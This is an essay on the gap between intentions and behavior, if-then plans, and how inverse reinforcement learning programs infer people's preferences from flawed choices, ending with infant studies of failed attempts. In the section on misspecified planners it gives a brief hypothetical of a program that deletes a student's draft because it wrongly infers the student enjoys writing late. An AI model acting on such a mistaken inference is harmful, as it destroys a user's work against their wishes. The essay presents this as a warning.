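People who report stronger intentions are more likely to act. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, so intention accounts for about 28% of the variance in behavior. This doesn't show that intentions cause behavior, because someone who already runs every morning will report a firm intention to run but would probably have run anyway.

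*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intention by d = 0.66 but behavior by only d = 0.36. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of the untreated group and did more of the intended behavior than 64% of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

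The true gap may be smaller. The figure of 0.66 is probably too high because Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which the treatment had significantly raised intentions. It is also easier to tick "strongly agree" on a questionnaire than to change one's diet, and some participants may have ticked it to please the researchers. On the other hand, McDermott (2016) contrasts this result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, in which changes in intention had even less effect on physical activity.

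The gap isn't a measure of weak volition either. Sheeran and Webb trace it mainly to people who intend to act but don't, and they list several reasons why. One is forgetting. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues, 8% of healthy young adults forgot what they intended to do after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else occupied their attention. People also miss brief opportunities or fail to prepare, as when someone firmly intends to use a condom but never buys any.

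Others change their ranking when the moment comes, like the gym member who prefers the sofa on Tuesday, so their volition hasn't failed. Such changes may explain much of the gap between intention and action, because the best sign that people will carry out an intention is that they still report it when researchers ask again later.

### A report on Christmas Eve

The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer divided the pursuit of a goal into four phases. A person first weighs competing wishes and settles on one, then looks for a chance to start, then acts, and finally compares the result with what they wanted. The first phase involves motivation. Getting started and keeping going involve volition, which here means more than the single step that starts a movement. According to *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020), Heckhausen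 and Gollwitzer found in 1987 that people's thoughts turn to planning once they have chosen a goal.

Gollwitzer thought that many people get stuck between choosing and starting. An intention like "I intend to get to know him" doesn't specify when to act. He proposed adding an *implementation intention*, which links an act to a situation. The person might decide to invite him to a party as soon as they meet at work.

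Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, first tested this by asking 111 female students in Munich to name an easy and a difficult project they intended to finish over the Christmas break. The projects included writing to a friend and settling a conflict with a boyfriend. The students had already planned when and where to start nearly two thirds of the projects. They completed difficult projects about three times as often when they had such a plan.

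But the students tended to make plans for projects they considered more important, had already put more into, and expected to complete with fewer obstacles. They may have finished those projects because they wanted more strongly to finish them, so this study can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of preference.

In the second study, the researchers asked everyone to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. They told a randomly chosen half to decide in advance exactly when and where they would write it. More than two thirds of this group finished on time, compared with about a third of the others. Since the planners were chosen at random, the two groups must have cared roughly equally about the task at the start. An observer who judged only by the reports that arrived would have concluded that the planners cared much more.

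A defender of revealed preference could reply that telling a researcher when and where you will write is a bit like making a promise. On this view, the planners had a new reason to write, just as Jill's promise gave her a reason to drink water. The second study doesn't rule this out. But in the third study, the researchers gave participants several opportunities to act on a goal in the laboratory, and those with plans acted promptly at the moments they had specified. A general sense of obligation would not obviously make people faster at those particular moments.

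According to Gollwitzer, an if-then plan makes the situation easier to notice and links it to the action, so that encountering the situation triggers the action with little further thought. Gollwitzer and Brandstatter describe this as the person delegating control to the situation. Habits work in much the same way, but a habit takes many repetitions to form, whereas a plan is supposed to create the link in a single mental act.

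Wanting still matters. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer report in *Goal Implementation* that plans helped people with a strong intention to reach the goal but not those with a weak one. We should expect this if a plan works only on the later links in the chain and can't supply a missing preference.

### From 94 tests to 642

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans, with more than 8,000 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.65. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* notes that most of these tests compared planners with people who had formed only the goal. The gain therefore came on top of any effect of the goal itself.

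The estimate has since shrunk. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analyzed 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. Plans worked better if they had an if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people were highly motivated. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* gives an average of 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behavior.

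Even these figures may be too high because of publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a trial that worked, and journals are more likely to accept it, so an average of published trials will exceed the true effect. Statisticians look for an excess of small studies with large effects and estimate what the average would be without it. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies to offset the excess, barely changed the overall average (0.35). Another method, which averages over many assumptions about which studies go unpublished, cut it to 0.15.

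| Estimate | d | Share of non-planners whom the average planner outdoes |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests (2006) | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| 642 tests, behavior only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes, larger correction | 0.15 | 56% |

Diet research shows the same decline. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) lists earlier estimates for healthy eating of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, the last of which fell to 0.12 after correction. The new analysis combined 12 comparisons, with 2,399 adults in total, of plans that linked a noticeable situation to a specific act. The control groups were also encouraged to eat more fruit and vegetables, but without the plans. Planners reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than the control groups (d = 0.20), and there was little sign of publication bias.

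Every one of those studies relied on what people said they had eaten. A person who has written "If it is lunchtime, then I will eat an apple" may remember eating more apples than they did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* summarizes a review by Presseau and colleagues in which planning had effects of 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported health behavior, but only 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured behavior.

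Weak studies don't always exaggerate, though. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a 2026 meta-analysis, puts the average effect at 0.31. Leaving out small studies with unusually large effects lowered it to 0.18, but leaving out studies with a high risk of bias raised it to 0.52. Plans probably help on average, but by much less than the Christmas study suggests.

### Remembering or resisting

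The effect differs widely between tasks. The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial in which 92% of people who planned their visit attended a medical screening, compared with 69% of those who made no plan. But Carrera and colleagues, who also offered gym members the $80 contracts, found no benefit from asking people to plan their workouts.

Their trial included 877 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. Half chose the days and hours when they would work out over the next two weeks, and could have them sent to their online calendars. The other half filled in a similar form about the previous two weeks. The planners then averaged 2.3 visits and the others 2.6. After adjusting for past attendance and other differences, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 2%.

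The members took the exercise seriously. Nine in ten planned at least one visit, and they were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had planned as on other days. But they planned seven visits on average, three times as many as they made. Their plans helped predict when they would go but did not make them go more often.

Melum and Martiny-Huenger would not count this as a test of if-then planning. They exclude plans such as running on Thursday at 6 p.m. because these lack a cue that a person can see or feel. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but it doesn't help defend the earlier results, because the students in the Christmas study also chose only a time and a place.

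A better explanation may be that plans mostly help people remember. In 2011, Milkman and colleagues tested planning prompts for flu shots on 3,272 people. Asking them to write down a date and a time increased vaccination, but only at sites where the clinic was open for a single day, so that anyone who forgot missed the chance. Gym members can go tomorrow instead, and a plan doesn't change the fact that many of them would rather stay home when the day comes.

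Calzolari and Nardotto found that simple reminders increased gym attendance, so forgetting plays some part in it. But in the planning trial, even members who used online calendars, and so could have received reminders of their planned visits, did not benefit.

Gollwitzer thinks plans do more than remind people to act. *Weakness of the will* (2014) cites extensive evidence that plans help people remember what they intended to do, but also holds that they help people stick to a goal when tempted. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, list attention control and decision making among the abilities that plans can improve. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group if-then plans and sending another group a text message at the right moment. If the message worked just as well, the plan would be little more than a mental reminder.

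Even if plans help only memory, they change behavior without changing preference. A person who forgets a flu shot still prefers to be vaccinated and never decided against it. The step that would have started them walking to the clinic didn't occur. An observer who infers indifference from the missed appointment makes the same mistake as one who infers it about the paralyzed man because his hand doesn't move.

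### Commitments and second thoughts

Remembering a plan doesn't help someone who no longer feels like following it. Philosophers disagree about what an earlier intention can do for such a person.

*Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026) summarizes Michael Bratman's view that an intention is a practical commitment to a plan of action. Such a commitment settles what to do, so the person can stop deliberating and work out how to do it. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer similarly distinguish choosing a goal from pursuing it. A preference doesn't settle what to do. Someone can prefer the coast to the mountains and still be wondering where to go on holiday.

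Bratman tests this idea on the case of Ann, which appears in *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023). Ann likes beer with dinner and a good book afterward, but she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she briefly prefers a second, though she feels no compulsion to drink it. According to the beta-delta model, she will drink it because she prefers it at the time. Bratman thinks she can rationally stick to her plan, in part because she can foresee that she will later be glad she did.

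Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) explains weakness of will in terms of commitments like Ann's. For Holton, a resolution consists of two intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation deflect the first. Weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily. It differs from akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment, because temptation often changes a person's judgment before they act. If Ann has come to think that a second beer would be best, she isn't acting against her judgment when she orders it, but she may still be weak-willed because she has dropped her resolution without good reason.

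Alida Liberman objects that the second intention is no less vulnerable to temptation than the first. If a strong wish to know what happens next tempts someone to watch another episode, it also tempts them to reconsider their resolution to turn off the television. She suggests that a resolution combines an intention with a *desire* not to reconsider it. This desire can survive the temptation because it rests separately on the person's wish to be someone who carries out their plans.

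Bruxvoort replies that this desire is just as vulnerable to temptation. On her view, tempting desires seem like reasons. A colleague's fresh donuts make eating one seem like a good idea and make the reasons against it harder to see. Rational people respond to reasons, so they can't hold off tempting desires just by having resolved to. Being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution, since a runner who never departs from a training plan is likely to end up injured.

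The objection works if a resolution is supposed to outweigh temptation in a fresh comparison, but it is less convincing if the resolution is not to make the comparison at all. Ann knew before dinner that a second beer would look good after the first, and she took this into account when she decided to have only one, so she learns nothing new when the second appeals to her. If temptation also distorts her view of the reasons, that is a good argument for not reconsidering with an empty glass in front of her. A runner with a sore knee, by contrast, has learned something new and should reconsider.

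An if-then plan might help Ann if it works as Gollwitzer says. She could decide that when the waiter offers another beer, she will ask for coffee, and she might then do so before she starts weighing the alternatives. The gym trial suggests that such a plan will often fail if she has all evening to reconsider. Bruxvoort recommends developing a character that isn't tempted in the first place. That would solve Ann's problem by changing what she wants, as tirzepatide did for people who wanted a large lunch.

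Willpower can also serve an intention that a person doesn't think is best. Koi, who builds on Holton, defines self-control as bringing behavior into line with an intention despite a competing motivation, whatever the person thinks of the intention. In an example from Alfred Mele, a youth called Bruce joins his friends in a burglary against his better judgment, and then needs self-control not to run away. Koi adds the example of Jenny, an injured athlete who has concluded that she should retire and can afford to. She resents the sport but keeps to her diet, sleep schedule and painful training. Someone watching her train would probably take her discipline as a sign of how much she wants to compete.

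## The donut shop and the vegetarian café: software that infers preferences from imperfect choices

A program that learned from records of Jenny's training would also infer that she wants to compete, unless its designers had allowed for people who keep to plans they no longer believe in. Engineers build such programs because it is hard to write down everything people want. For a self-driving car, for example, it is easier to record what good drivers do, infer what they are trying to achieve, and have the car pursue the same goals on new roads.

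### Reasoning backward from behavior

These programs model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number for how much the person values each state or action. The planner turns the reward function into behavior, including any errors the person makes. A program can use the two together to predict what the person will do.

Inverse planning runs this prediction backward. It starts with what the person did and infers which reward functions would have led the planner to do it. The machine-learning version, inverse reinforcement learning, goes back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function to pursue.

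The backward step uses Bayes' rule:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how probable the reward function R seemed before the behavior was observed, and P(behavior | R) is how probable that behavior would be if R were correct. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The planner determines P(behavior | R), so a program with the wrong planner can reach the wrong conclusion no matter how much behavior it records.

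Most programs assume that people choose well, apart from some random noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common version. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

P(choice) ∝ exp(α × value)

If α is 0, people choose at random, and as α grows they pick the best option more reliably. With α = 1, someone who values a café one point more than a donut shop will choose the café 73% of the time, and someone who values it three points more will choose it 95% of the time. Under this rule, how often a person makes mistakes shows how strong their preference is.

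### Ten days of smoking

This assumption works badly for people who make the same mistake every day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes daily but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

Suppose this smoker has said that they want to quit, so a program starts with a 90% probability that they value a day without smoking one point more than a day with it, and a 10% probability that they value smoking one point more. With α = 1, each day of smoking is 2.7 times as likely if they prefer to smoke. After one such day, the probability that they want to quit falls to 77%. After five days it is 6%, and after ten it is about 1 in 2,400.

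Whatever made the smoker light up today will probably still be there tomorrow, but the rule treats each cigarette as an independent mistake. Under the rule, a person who slips today is no more likely to slip tomorrow, so ten slips in a row are almost impossible.

The program does better if it also considers a smoker who wants to quit but gives in to temptation. Suppose it initially assigns a 30% probability to this kind of smoker, 60% to a would-be quitter who only slips at random, and 10% to a person who prefers smoking. Suppose also that temptation makes smoking exactly as likely as a preference for it would. After ten days, the program has practically ruled out random slips. It now assigns a 75% probability to the smoker giving in to temptation and 25% to the smoker preferring to smoke.

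That is the same three-to-one ratio as at the start, and another year of smoking would not change it. The program has inferred that the smoking is not accidental, but its estimate of what the smoker wants comes entirely from its starting assumptions.

### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues built a planner that can have false beliefs and can be time-inconsistent. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. With k = 1 and time in minutes, waiting one minute halves an outcome's value, but waiting eleven minutes instead of ten reduces it by only a twelfth. Like the beta-delta model of gym attendance, hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's ranking of outcomes as they get closer.

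The main example is Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. She sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to another branch of the same shop, which was slightly closer. Her route therefore makes little sense if she simply wanted either a donut or the café.

Some invented numbers show how a consistent set of tastes could produce it. A donut is worth 8 to Alice when she eats it and −4 a minute later. A meal at the café is worth 2 at once and 8 a minute later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 4 in total and the meal 10. The donut shop on her route is three minutes away, and the café is five.

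| Where Alice is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| After one minute | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| After two minutes | 2.67 | 2.10 |
| At the donut shop | 6.00 | 2.67 |

At the start, the donut is worth 8/4 − 4/5 = 1.2 to Alice and the café 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.48, so she heads for the café. By the time she reaches the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café 2.67, so she goes in. Alice is naive because she expected her ranking to stay the same.

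Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. With these numbers, a detour of one minute is worthwhile, because a café six minutes away is worth 1.29 to her at the start. If the detour takes two minutes, the café is worth only 1.14, so she goes straight for a donut. An observer who saw her go for the donut would have no sign that she thinks the café is better on the whole.

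Suppose Alice makes no random errors, and a program knows all of these numbers except the later benefit of the café meal. She passed up the other branch, which was just under three minutes away, so the benefit must be at least about 6. But she went into the donut shop when the café was only two minutes farther on, so the benefit must be less than about 21. Anywhere in this range, the café is worth more to her in total than the donut, so her walk is evidence that she prefers the café, even though it ended in the donut shop.

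The real program had to estimate much more at once, including the person's beliefs, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It inferred from Alice's walk that either she was naive or her choices were extremely noisy.

Evans and colleagues then gave the model three walks by one person. Two ended at a donut shop, and one reached the café by Beth's longer route. The model inferred a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts, and had to treat the longer route as noise.

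A probability of 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it rises if the program initially assigns a lower probability to very noisy choices. But the result shows that how a person gets somewhere can be better evidence of their preferences than how often they go there.

### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's and rated four explanations. They gave the highest ratings to Alice having given in to temptation and Beth having avoided it. They gave lower ratings to explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk. However, the participants had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew the walker had accurate information about the restaurants.

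Other people saw the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation. Some suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer donut shop, or that she liked the other branch better. In this version of Beth's walk, a noodle shop on her route was closed, and some people thought she had been heading there and settled for the café.

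The program's three leading explanations were the same as people's. It also rated temptation lower, because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and 54% inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the program's 59%, but with so few people it is hard to distinguish from an even split.

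These experiments test whether the program infers preferences the way an ordinary onlooker would, and it roughly does. But onlookers can be wrong about what people want, as they often are about dieters. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgment.

### Opposite desires, same behavior

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which errors their walkers could make. No program can learn both the errors and the preferences from behavior without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

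They imagined a program that already knows exactly what a person will do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, for any reward function whatsoever, there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behavior. For a person who smokes every day, the possibilities include these:

| What smoking is worth to the person | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the most valuable option |
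| −1 | Takes the least valuable option |
| 0 | Smokes regardless of what anything is worth |
| 2 now and −3 later | Takes the best option after heavy discounting |

A program can't use behavior to rule out the anti-rational smoker, who hates smoking and always does what they hate, though most people would dismiss this explanation. Suppose a planner p maximizes the reward R, and an opposite planner, −p, minimizes whatever reward it is given. Minimizing −R is the same as maximizing R, so −p with −R produces the same behavior as p with R in every possible situation.

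The difference matters as soon as the program tries to help. A free pack of cigarettes benefits the rational smoker but harms the anti-rational one, who will smoke them anyway. The program has no safe option, because whatever it does, some reward function fits the behavior and makes the program's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The smoker's words don't settle the matter either, because speaking is also behavior. An anti-rational smoker who wanted to be understood would say the opposite of what they meant. An observer who treats "I want to quit" as evidence of wanting to quit has to assume that people mostly try to tell the truth and succeed. This assumption is reasonable, but the observer can't establish it by watching people.

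### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An anti-rational planner seems needlessly complicated, so we might expect this preference to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a maximizer into a minimizer adds little more than a minus sign to the program, and so does reversing the rewards. The program for the anti-rational explanation is therefore barely longer than the one for the rational explanation.

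Choosing the simplest explanation can even lead to a useless one. A planner and a reward function together determine the person's behavior, so they can't be much simpler than a description of that behavior. The theory that a person values nothing and just does what they do is almost exactly as simple as that description.

A sensible account of a human being, on the other hand, has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, people pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the account longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Their proofs about the other explanations assume a programming language that can express steps like "reverse the sign" briefly, as ordinary languages can.

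People nevertheless judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behavior. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as approximately rational.

It may also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who might want to win money from her opponent, Bob, or to flatter him by losing. She calls his bet. If she called because her cards gave her a better than even chance of winning, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence suggested that she would lose, she wants to flatter him. She makes the same call in both cases, but anyone who could read her reasoning would know which goal she had.

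Reading a brain this way requires knowing what its signals stand for. Researchers could interpret the signals from the paralyzed man's motor cortex only because they had trained the decoder on movements they asked him to attempt.

### Learning the errors as well

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to find minimal assumptions under which a program could learn a person's biases. They first assumed that people plan in the same way in similar situations. This rules out someone who pursues their goals rationally in one maze and works against them in the next, but not someone who works against them in every maze.

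They therefore needed another assumption and tried two. One was that the person's choices are close to optimal. The other was that what the person wants is already known for some tasks, so the program can learn what mistakes they make there before inferring what they want in other tasks.

The tests used simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others were shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, or they discounted future rewards hyperbolically. Half of all the walkers also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate how the walkers planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by relying on those inferences.

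On average, the network scored 90% when it first trained on tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it started from the assumption that walkers were close to optimal. It scored 80% when the researchers trained it to expect Boltzmann rationality instead, and 67% when they trained it to expect perfect rationality.

The network was only an approximate planner, which made it less accurate. The following results are for walkers who planned perfectly. The last column shows how well each method predicted their moves in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved.

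| Method | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 98% | 26% |
| Network that first studied known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Network that started close to optimal | 89% | 64% |
| Network with neither assumption | 3% | 72% |

The network with neither assumption predicted the walkers' moves most accurately but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. The exact planner predicted their moves least accurately, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it identified their goals almost perfectly. A company that judged these programs by their predictions would choose the one that was worst at inferring what its users want.

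The researchers could see the failure because they had simulated these walkers and knew their true rewards, but the same failure could easily go unnoticed with real people.

### When the planner is wrong

Having the right reward function may not matter if a program only has to imitate people, but it matters a great deal if the program is trying to find out what they actually want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is concerned with the second case. It argues that no model of human planning will ever be completely accurate outside very narrow settings, so researchers need to know how large an error they can tolerate.

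Shah and colleagues give an example of how a plausible model can go wrong. A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before it is due, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people tend to. But a program that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

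Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of human errors can badly distort the inferred rewards, and that making the model more accurate can reduce the distortion.

But Skalse and Abate also show that even a perfect model may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. Each comes one step after the last, and the person divides the value of an outcome t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

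A second person, with invented values, would do the same for different reasons:

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |

For the second person, joining and going home is worth 1 at the start, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1, so they go home, as the first person does. At each step, both people prefer the action they take by one point, so they would also make random errors equally often. Yet if they stopped discounting the future, the first would exercise and the second would join the gym and never go.

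Even with an exact model of how both people discount, including the fact that they are naive, a program could record this choice a million times and still be unable to infer which of them wants to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment, the behavior of someone who discounts hyperbolically fits at least two reward functions, and that a person without the bias would behave differently under each.

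*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains how researchers can obtain a single answer anyway, for example by fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. In the gym example, the only action after exercising is to enjoy the benefits, so with this method the researcher has to choose the value of those benefits. If the researcher sets it to zero, the inferred rewards describe someone who likes joining gyms and dislikes exercise. That may be good enough for predicting memberships, but it doesn't show what members want.

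In theory, a different choice could distinguish the two people. Suppose the gym also offered a slightly cheaper membership with compulsory visits. The naive person who wants to be fit would take it, because they expect to go anyway. The person who just likes being a member would pay a little more to avoid the visits. But real gym members have signed contracts both to go more and to go less, which suggests that actual choices would be harder to interpret.

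### More realistic planners, and tests

Researchers in 2026 still have to make assumptions about how people plan, but those assumptions have become more realistic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who played a road-crossing game and 47 who played a driving game. The standard method assumes that players consider the entire future. Kim and colleagues instead used several planners that shared one reward function but planned different distances ahead, and their program learned which planners best matched the players in each situation.

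This raised the program's accuracy in predicting moves from 55% to 65% in the road-crossing game and from 63% to 72% in the driving game. The inferred rewards were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement seems to come from a better account of how people plan. Given what happened in Shah and colleagues' grids, the better predictions don't by themselves show that the rewards are right.

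Inferred rewards are hard to test on people because nobody can look up the correct answer. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, partly avoided this problem by studying AI language models, which they could instruct to have particular priorities. They wrote 24 profiles that differed in how much the model should care about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games that brought these aims into conflict.

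Abels and colleagues inferred both the models' priorities and their flaws, such as shortsighted planning, discounting and occasional lapses, from their choices. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions. Allowing for flaws also predicted choices the researchers had held back better than assuming optimal planning did. Preferences measured by 15 standard tests outside the games did not consistently predict how the models played. These results are encouraging for inferring priorities and flaws together, but an instruction to care about the environment is only a stand-in for caring about it, and people may have quite different flaws.

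People may also still be finding out what they like. Someone might watch many kinds of film before discovering that they prefer thrillers, so their early choices would be a poor guide to their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a program can learn by watching such a person. If the program can assume only that the person's choices eventually become about as good as the best option, it can work out which option is best, but not how much the person values the others.

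Software can learn more about preferences from a person who makes Boltzmann errors, choosing better options more often but not always, than from one who always chooses perfectly. Given how noisy the person's choices are, the program can count how often they choose each option and work out how much they value it relative to the others.

A program can't detect some errors, however many choices it observes. Suppose a diner fails to notice one good meal in four. If a café serves good meals 80% of the time, the diner will experience it as good 60% of the time and will choose exactly like an unbiased diner whose café is good 60% of the time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program that sees only choices can do no better than chance at telling the two diners apart.

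They propose that programs test people instead of just watching them. Their method works for confirmation bias, in which a diner who expects good meals explains away the bad ones. If the program arranges a series of bad meals, an unbiased diner will soon go elsewhere, but a biased diner will keep coming back. In simulations, the two types became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the program could choose where they ate, and after 27 if it could not. But the test doesn't work on the diner who overlooks one good meal in four, because that diner notices every bad meal and leaves as soon as the unbiased one does.

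Real customers would not put up with 16 bad meals, and Biechy and colleagues think nobody should be allowed to fabricate such outcomes for real users. They recommend testing people only with their consent, when little is at stake, and with genuine evidence against their beliefs.

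## Failed attempts: how children and programs read a goal nobody reached

People can often tell what someone is trying to do without running any tests, even if the attempt fails. Someone who sees a stranger tug at a stuck drawer and give up will assume the stranger wanted to open it. Children seem to make such inferences before they can explain them.

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether children can infer a goal from failed attempts. It studied 40 children aged 18 months, using five toys they could not have seen before. The toys included a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder and a small dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard on its ends.

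Ten children watched an adult use each toy as intended three times. Another ten watched the adult try and fail three times. For example, the adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the beads fell beside the cylinder. The adult missed in a different way each time and showed no frustration. A third group watched the adult handle the toys in other ways, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

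| What the child had seen | Toys used as intended, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 3.8 |
| The adult trying and failing | 4.0 |
| The adult handling the toys in other ways | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

Children who saw only failed attempts did what the adult was trying to do as often as children who saw the adult succeed. If they had just been copying the adult's movements, they would have dropped the beads on the table. Children this age do copy pointless actions, and nine of the ten who saw the toys handled in other ways repeated at least one of those movements.

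Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to 60 other children. Half of them watched a woman's hand slip off the end, and half watched mechanical pincers make the same movements. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the woman and only 10% after seeing the pincers. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds interpret the movements of people, but not of machines, in terms of goals. However, no group saw the pincers succeed, so children may simply be less inclined to learn from a machine.

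### Did the children see a goal, or just the toys?

An infant who sees beads touch the rim of a cylinder may work out what the cylinder is for without inferring what the person holding the beads wants. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested whether this could explain Meltzoff's results. For one group of 19-month-olds, the experimenter used the toy behind a screen and then revealed the result. These infants saw no attempt, but they used the toys as intended 48% of the time, compared with 54% for infants who saw failed attempts and 25% for those who saw the toys handled in other ways.

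In a second experiment, with 17-month-olds, the experimenter held the parts of most toys close together without trying to do anything with them. Infants then used the toys as intended 48% of the time, compared with 44% after failed attempts. Huang and Charman (2005) later ran experiments with videos and also concluded that infants learn partly from how the objects move.

The infants' first actions also pose a problem for Meltzoff's account. In the 2002 study, 19-month-olds who had seen the adult succeed began with the intended action 60% of the time, but those who had seen failed attempts did so only 32% of the time. It isn't obvious why infants who understood the goal would do something else first.

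These groups had only ten infants each, and similar scores don't prove that the infants were reasoning the same way. Huang and colleagues also report that in 1999 Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated Meltzoff's result with 18-month-olds but not with 12-month-olds. In that study, seeing only the finished result helped less than seeing a failed attempt.

The dumbbell is the hardest toy for the critics to explain because its two halves start out joined, so a hand slipping off the end doesn't bring any parts closer together. The contrast between the hand and the pincers is the best evidence that the children understood the goal, even though no group saw the pincers succeed. Meltzoff did not claim more than this, and allowed that the children may have seen a goal in the action without thinking about the adult's mind.

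Researchers can also avoid this problem by testing how infants judge people instead of what they copy. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023), infants aged 8 and 15 months watched someone try and fail to open a box with a toy inside. The toy was then swapped with one in another box, so opening the original box would no longer give the person the original toy. Two helpers opened different boxes, and the infants evaluated them differently, although they had never seen the person succeed.

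### Not wanting and not being able

People who find a task hard often decline it, so they leave no failed attempt to interpret and look like people who don't care. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, explains that researchers compare reactions to failed attempts, accidents, impossible tasks and deliberate failures because the outcome is the same but the intentions differ.

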